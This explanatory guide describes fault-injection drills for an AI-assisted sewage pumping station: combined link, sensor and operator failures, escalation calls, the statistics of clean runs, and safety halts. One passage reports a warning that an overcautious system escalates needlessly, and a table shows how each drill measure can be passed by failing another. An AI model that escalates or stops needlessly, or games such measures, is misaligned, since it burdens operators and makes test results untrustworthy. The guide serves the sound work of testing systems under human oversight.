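Run 1 is the control, like the matched fault-free runs in the agent experiments. Runs 4 and 6 don't test escalation, because the silent operator receives no call. The engineers record "no result" for escalation in those runs but still check that the station didn't call the deputy needlessly.

Run 8 is worth doing because storms can make all three faults more likely at the same time. Suppose the station has four sensor conflicts a year, the link is down 1% of the time and the duty operator misses 5% of calls. If the faults were independent, all three would coincide 4 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. But if two of the four conflicts happen during storms, when the link is down 20% of the time and the operator misses 30% of calls, those two alone give 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12 coincidences a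 year, or about one every eight years.

The table uses only one version of each fault. Earlier sections described six ways to disconnect a machine, six sensor faults and four kinds of operator absence. If "no fault" is added as an option for each, there are 7 × 7 × 5 = 245 combinations, and few utilities could run them all with real people. AWS recommends ranking faults by how often they occur and how much harm they do, using reviews of past incidents where possible. Microsoft advises increasing the risk in steps, which here means running the single faults before the pairs and leaving run 8 until last.

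### The combined run

The engineers choose a dry day with an inflow of 60 litres a second. Under the cloud plan, the station pumps out 100 litres a second until the water reaches 1.5 metres, so the level falls by 6 centimetres a minute. If the level sensor got stuck reading 2 metres, a station that relied on it would keep pumping until the pumps drew in air.

Runs 1 to 7 pass. The table shows run 8 and its repeat on another day after a correction. Times are in minutes and seconds after the engineers cut the link.

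| Time | Event or expected response | First attempt | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Engineers cut the cloud link | Station follows the stored plan | Same |
| 1:00 | Engineers freeze the level reading at 2.00 metres | No visible effect | Same |
| 4:20 | Camera reads 1.80 metres, so the readings conflict | Conflict detected | Same |
| By 4:50 | Station holds the preset rate | At 4:32 | At 4:31 |
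| Straight afterwards | Station calls the duty operator | At 4:35, no answer | At 4:34, no answer |
| Two minutes later | Station calls the deputy | No call | At 6:34 |
| Within two more minutes | Deputy acknowledges | Never | At 7:20 |
| Within five minutes of the call | Deputy chooses an acceptable option | Never | At 9:05 |
| 20:00 | Engineers restore the link, and the correction appears once in the cloud log | No correction to upload; test director had ended the run at 16:35 | One entry |

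The 30-second limit starts when the readings conflict, which in this run is 3 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensor freezes. If the pumps had removed water exactly as fast as it flowed in, the level would have stayed at 2 metres and the frozen reading would have remained correct. The engineers should record such a run as "no result".

The first attempt failed because the station's computer stored only the duty operator's number. The deputy changed every week, so the software looked up the deputy's number in a rota in the cloud. In run 5 the duty operator answered, so the rota wasn't needed. In run 7 the cloud link was working, so the software could get the number. Run 8 was the only run that needed the rota while the link was down, and the station couldn't call the deputy without the number, even though its modem could have made the call.

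A team in a hurry might have missed this by doing only runs 1, 5, 6 and 7, all of which passed. Those runs look like a sensible half of the programme because they include every pairing of two conditions, such as a working link with a silent operator, or a frozen sensor with an operator who answers.

The engineers fixed the fault by copying the rota to the station every night. This creates a smaller problem, because after a week offline the station would call last week's deputy. The next version of the drill should include an out-of-date rota, and the station should call a fixed control-room number if the rota has expired.

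A discussion might have found the original fault with less effort. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends training people first, then holding a tabletop exercise, then a functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated environment. Tests of the working system usually come last. Asking "where does the deputy's number come from?" during the tabletop exercise would have exposed the fault, provided that someone present knew the answer. If everyone believed that the station stored both numbers, they would have discovered the mistake only by running the drill.

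### Seven measures and how to cheat them

The table defines each measure and gives one way to do well on it at the expense of another.

| Measure | Definition | How to pass it by failing another |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Share of runs with a sensor conflict in which the station didn't hold the preset rate within 30 seconds | Hold the rate at the slightest disagreement, which causes needless stops |
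| Needless stops | Share of runs without a conflict in which it held the rate anyway | Ignore all but huge disagreements, which causes missed stops |
| Missed escalations | Share of runs that needed a person in which the station didn't make every call it should have made | Call both operators about everything, which causes needless escalations |
| Needless escalations | Share of runs that needed nobody in which it called someone | Never call, which causes missed escalations |
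| Time to acknowledgement | Time from the start of the conflict until an authorised person acknowledges it; report the median and the longest | Reward quick answers, which encourages people to choose before reading |
| Correct decisions | Share of runs that needed a decision in which an authorised person chose an acceptable option in time | Send so much information that reading it delays the acknowledgement |
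| Log completeness | Share of required entries, including failed calls, that appear correctly and only once | Save every entry before acting, which can delay the stop |

Pittorino and Roveri also want researchers to report missed and unnecessary escalations separately. They discuss small models that pass difficult inputs to larger ones, and warn that an overcautious system escalates so often that it loses the savings it was built for. At the pumping station, unnecessary escalations disrupt the operators' sleep.

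Suppose the engineers lower the conflict threshold from 20 to 5 centimetres. The station never misses a conflict, but ripples on the water cause a false alarm every five nights. If a real conflict occurs once in 200 nights, the operator receives 41 calls in that time, and only one is real. After enough false alarms, the operator may stop hurrying to the phone. A system with no missed stops could therefore lead to the unanswered calls that the drill has to simulate.

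If the station automatically stopped using the preset rate whenever the difference fell below 20 centimetres, readings hovering around that threshold could make it switch back and forth every few seconds. Pittorino and Roveri call this "chattering" and recommend recording how often a system switches. The expected response prevents chattering by keeping the preset rate until a person changes it.

The results also depend on which runs are counted. Four of the eight runs (3, 5, 7 and 8) needed a person. In the first round, somebody acknowledged the conflict after 40 seconds in run 3, 45 seconds in run 5 and 2 minutes 50 seconds in run 7, and then made the correct decision each time. Those three runs give an average acknowledgement time of 1 minute 25 seconds and a correct-decision rate of 100%. Nobody responded in run 8, so the rate across all four runs is 75%, and the average time omits a run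 that was never acknowledged.

If the software creates a log entry only when someone answers an alert, the log can look complete even though the unanswered alerts are missing. The observers therefore need their own list of what happened, timed by their own clock, to compare with the station's log.

### What a series of clean runs proves

After the correction, the engineers repeat all eight runs and the station passes each one. This is encouraging, but a system that fails one run in ten would also pass all eight 43% of the time.

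The limits given earlier for 30 and 300 repeated forklift tests come from a short calculation. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. With fewer cases, the exact formula is noticeably more accurate.

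| Runs without a failure | 3 / n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 31% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.1% | Just under 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

After 59 clean runs, a failure rate above 5% is hard to believe, but the true rate could still be zero or 4%, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

At one combined run a month, 59 runs would take nearly five years, and the software would change many times before then. A simulator can do them overnight, but with a program in place of the operators. The simulated runs would give the utility a bound for the stop, the calls and the upload, but its evidence about the operators would still come from a handful of live runs.

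Many faults can be found without statistics. The missing phone number made run 8 fail every time, so one attempt was enough to find it. Large numbers of runs help find failures that happen only sometimes, such as a camera misreading the scale when the sun is low.

#### Repeats of one scenario

The bound applies only to situations like those in the runs. The station might meet 100 equally common situations, always handling 90 of them correctly and always failing in the other 10. If the engineers repeat one of the 90 situations 59 times, they get 59 passes and a bound of 5%, although the station's failure rate is 10%. If they instead draw a situation at random for each run, the chance of 59 passes is 0.9^59, or about one in 500.

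*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. ExecutiveGov summarises "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. A drill's pass rate on one dry morning is like benchmark accuracy, but a utility wants the equivalent of generalized accuracy.

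The engineers should therefore vary the weather, the time of day, the water level at which the sensor freezes, the order of the faults and the people on call. Testing in a storm matters most because the danger is then rising water instead of falling water, the deadline shrinks from 53 minutes to 24, and spray may blur the camera image. Even a hundred passes in dry weather would be very little evidence that the system can handle a storm.

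Runs on the same day also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs a day and r is the similarity of results within a day, from 0 to 1. With ten runs on each of six days and an r of 0.3, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 60 / 3.7 = 16 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 17% instead of 5%. Operators make the problem worse, because a deputy who has answered nine test calls in one morning will expect the tenth.

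#### After a failure

When a run fails, the engineers can't leave it out and keep the passes. With one failure, they would need 93 runs instead of 59 to show the failure rate is below 5%. If they correct the software, the earlier passes belong to an older version, and strictly speaking the count starts again. They might reasonably keep some old results if the correction couldn't have affected them. For example, copying the rota to the station shouldn't change how the software compares two sensor readings. But the engineers should write down their reasons for keeping those results before they see the new ones.

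### Protecting the station during the drill

A drill that freezes the only level sensor on a working station removes a real safeguard, so the engineers rehearse the whole sequence in a simulator first. At the station, they install a temporary gauge that the control software doesn't use. The test director watches it and ends the run if any of the following happens:

- the water falls below 1.3 metres or rises above 3 metres
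- more than 90 litres a second flow in
- any station covered by the same operators raises a real alarm
- the director loses contact with the technician at the pumps.

The technician stands at a panel with a switch that bypasses the model and gives direct control of the pumps. The limit of 1.3 metres leaves time to use the switch. Even if the model wrongly ran the pumps at their maximum of 150 litres a second, the water would take 133 seconds to fall the remaining 30 centimetres. The technician tests the switch before the first run, because a broken manual control would make the drill unsafe.

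AWS recommends checking in a test environment that the halt conditions trigger. Grance and colleagues want every member of the test team to be able to end a test immediately if someone's safety or the organisation's security is at risk. They also recommend that the test plan include the steps for ending a test early and a list of emergency numbers. At the pumping station, "end the run" should mean the same five actions every time: take manual control, unfreeze the sensor, restore the link, return the duty operator's phone and tell the deputy.

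Test alerts need a mark so that nobody sends a repair crew or warns the public about an invented fault. But a message that begins with "DRILL" may change how quickly the deputy reacts. One compromise is to let the phone ring as usual and reveal the drill only after the deputy acknowledges the call. The acknowledgement time is then realistic, and the deputy knows it's a test before making the decision. Any alert without the mark is real and ends the drill.

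The logged data should also keep the mark, or the cloud service might use a frozen reading or a test correction to plan the next day. After the drill, a technician confirms that the level reading is changing again, because an injected fault left in place would become a real one.

While the duty operator isn't answering, another qualified person has to take real calls from every station on the list. Grance and colleagues also advise warning people who aren't taking part but may notice the effects, such as the staff of the treatment works that receives the water.

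### Planning and repeating it

Grance and colleagues describe planning documents that suit this drill well. A master list gives the simulated events in order and the expected response to each. A separate script gives the exact time, sender, recipient, channel and text of every message the organisers will send. Grance and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario short, because participants otherwise spend their time criticising it. They also say that people who know the details of a test shouldn't take part in it. For example, the engineer who wrote the escalation software can observe but shouldn't be the deputy.

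The organisers hold a debriefing immediately after the test, then write a report with recommendations. The person in charge of the plan assigns the corrections. AWS also recommends repeating the experiment after each correction. Once the system passes, the experiment should become an automatic test that runs with every software change.

AWS's *REL12-BP05 Conduct game days regularly* recommends telling everyone involved the date, time and scenario in advance, especially for a first game day. That suits the pumping station's first drill. When a later drill measures how long the deputy takes to answer, the deputy should know only the month, as in the warehouse.

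Official advice on how often to run drills varies widely. AWS recommends monthly fault injection and quarterly game days for AI agents, and says failed tests should block new software releases. Grance and colleagues recommend exercises at regular intervals and after changes to the organisation or its plans. They mention yearly exercises or tests as a minimum for US federal agencies, and suggest testing more often where staff turnover is high. Neither source gives evidence for its recommended intervals.

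Longer intervals between drills leave faults hidden for longer, though, and the delay is easy to estimate. If a fault such as a wrong phone number is equally likely to appear on any day, it stays hidden for half the interval on average, which is about two weeks with monthly drills and six months with yearly ones. A reasonable schedule for the station would run the cheap tests more often than the expensive ones.

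| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Before every software release | All eight combinations in the simulator, in varied weather, with a program in place of the operators |
| Every month | One sensor conflict at the station, with a real call to the duty operator |
| Every quarter | The combined run, with the real deputy |
| After a change of staff, phone provider, sensor or rota software | Every run that depends on what changed |

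Guidance for AI in industrial plants is still developing. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, covers AI in the systems that run essential public services. It warns that models can drift over time and that people or software can bypass safety processes. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, it also stresses human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, all of which the pumping station drill tests. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed adding or expanding guidance on AI, edge computing and cloud services in the institute's security guide for such plants. Until that revision is complete, a utility can take its planning documents from the 2006 guide and its fault injection methods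 from AWS, but it has to work out how long its own tank takes to overflow.
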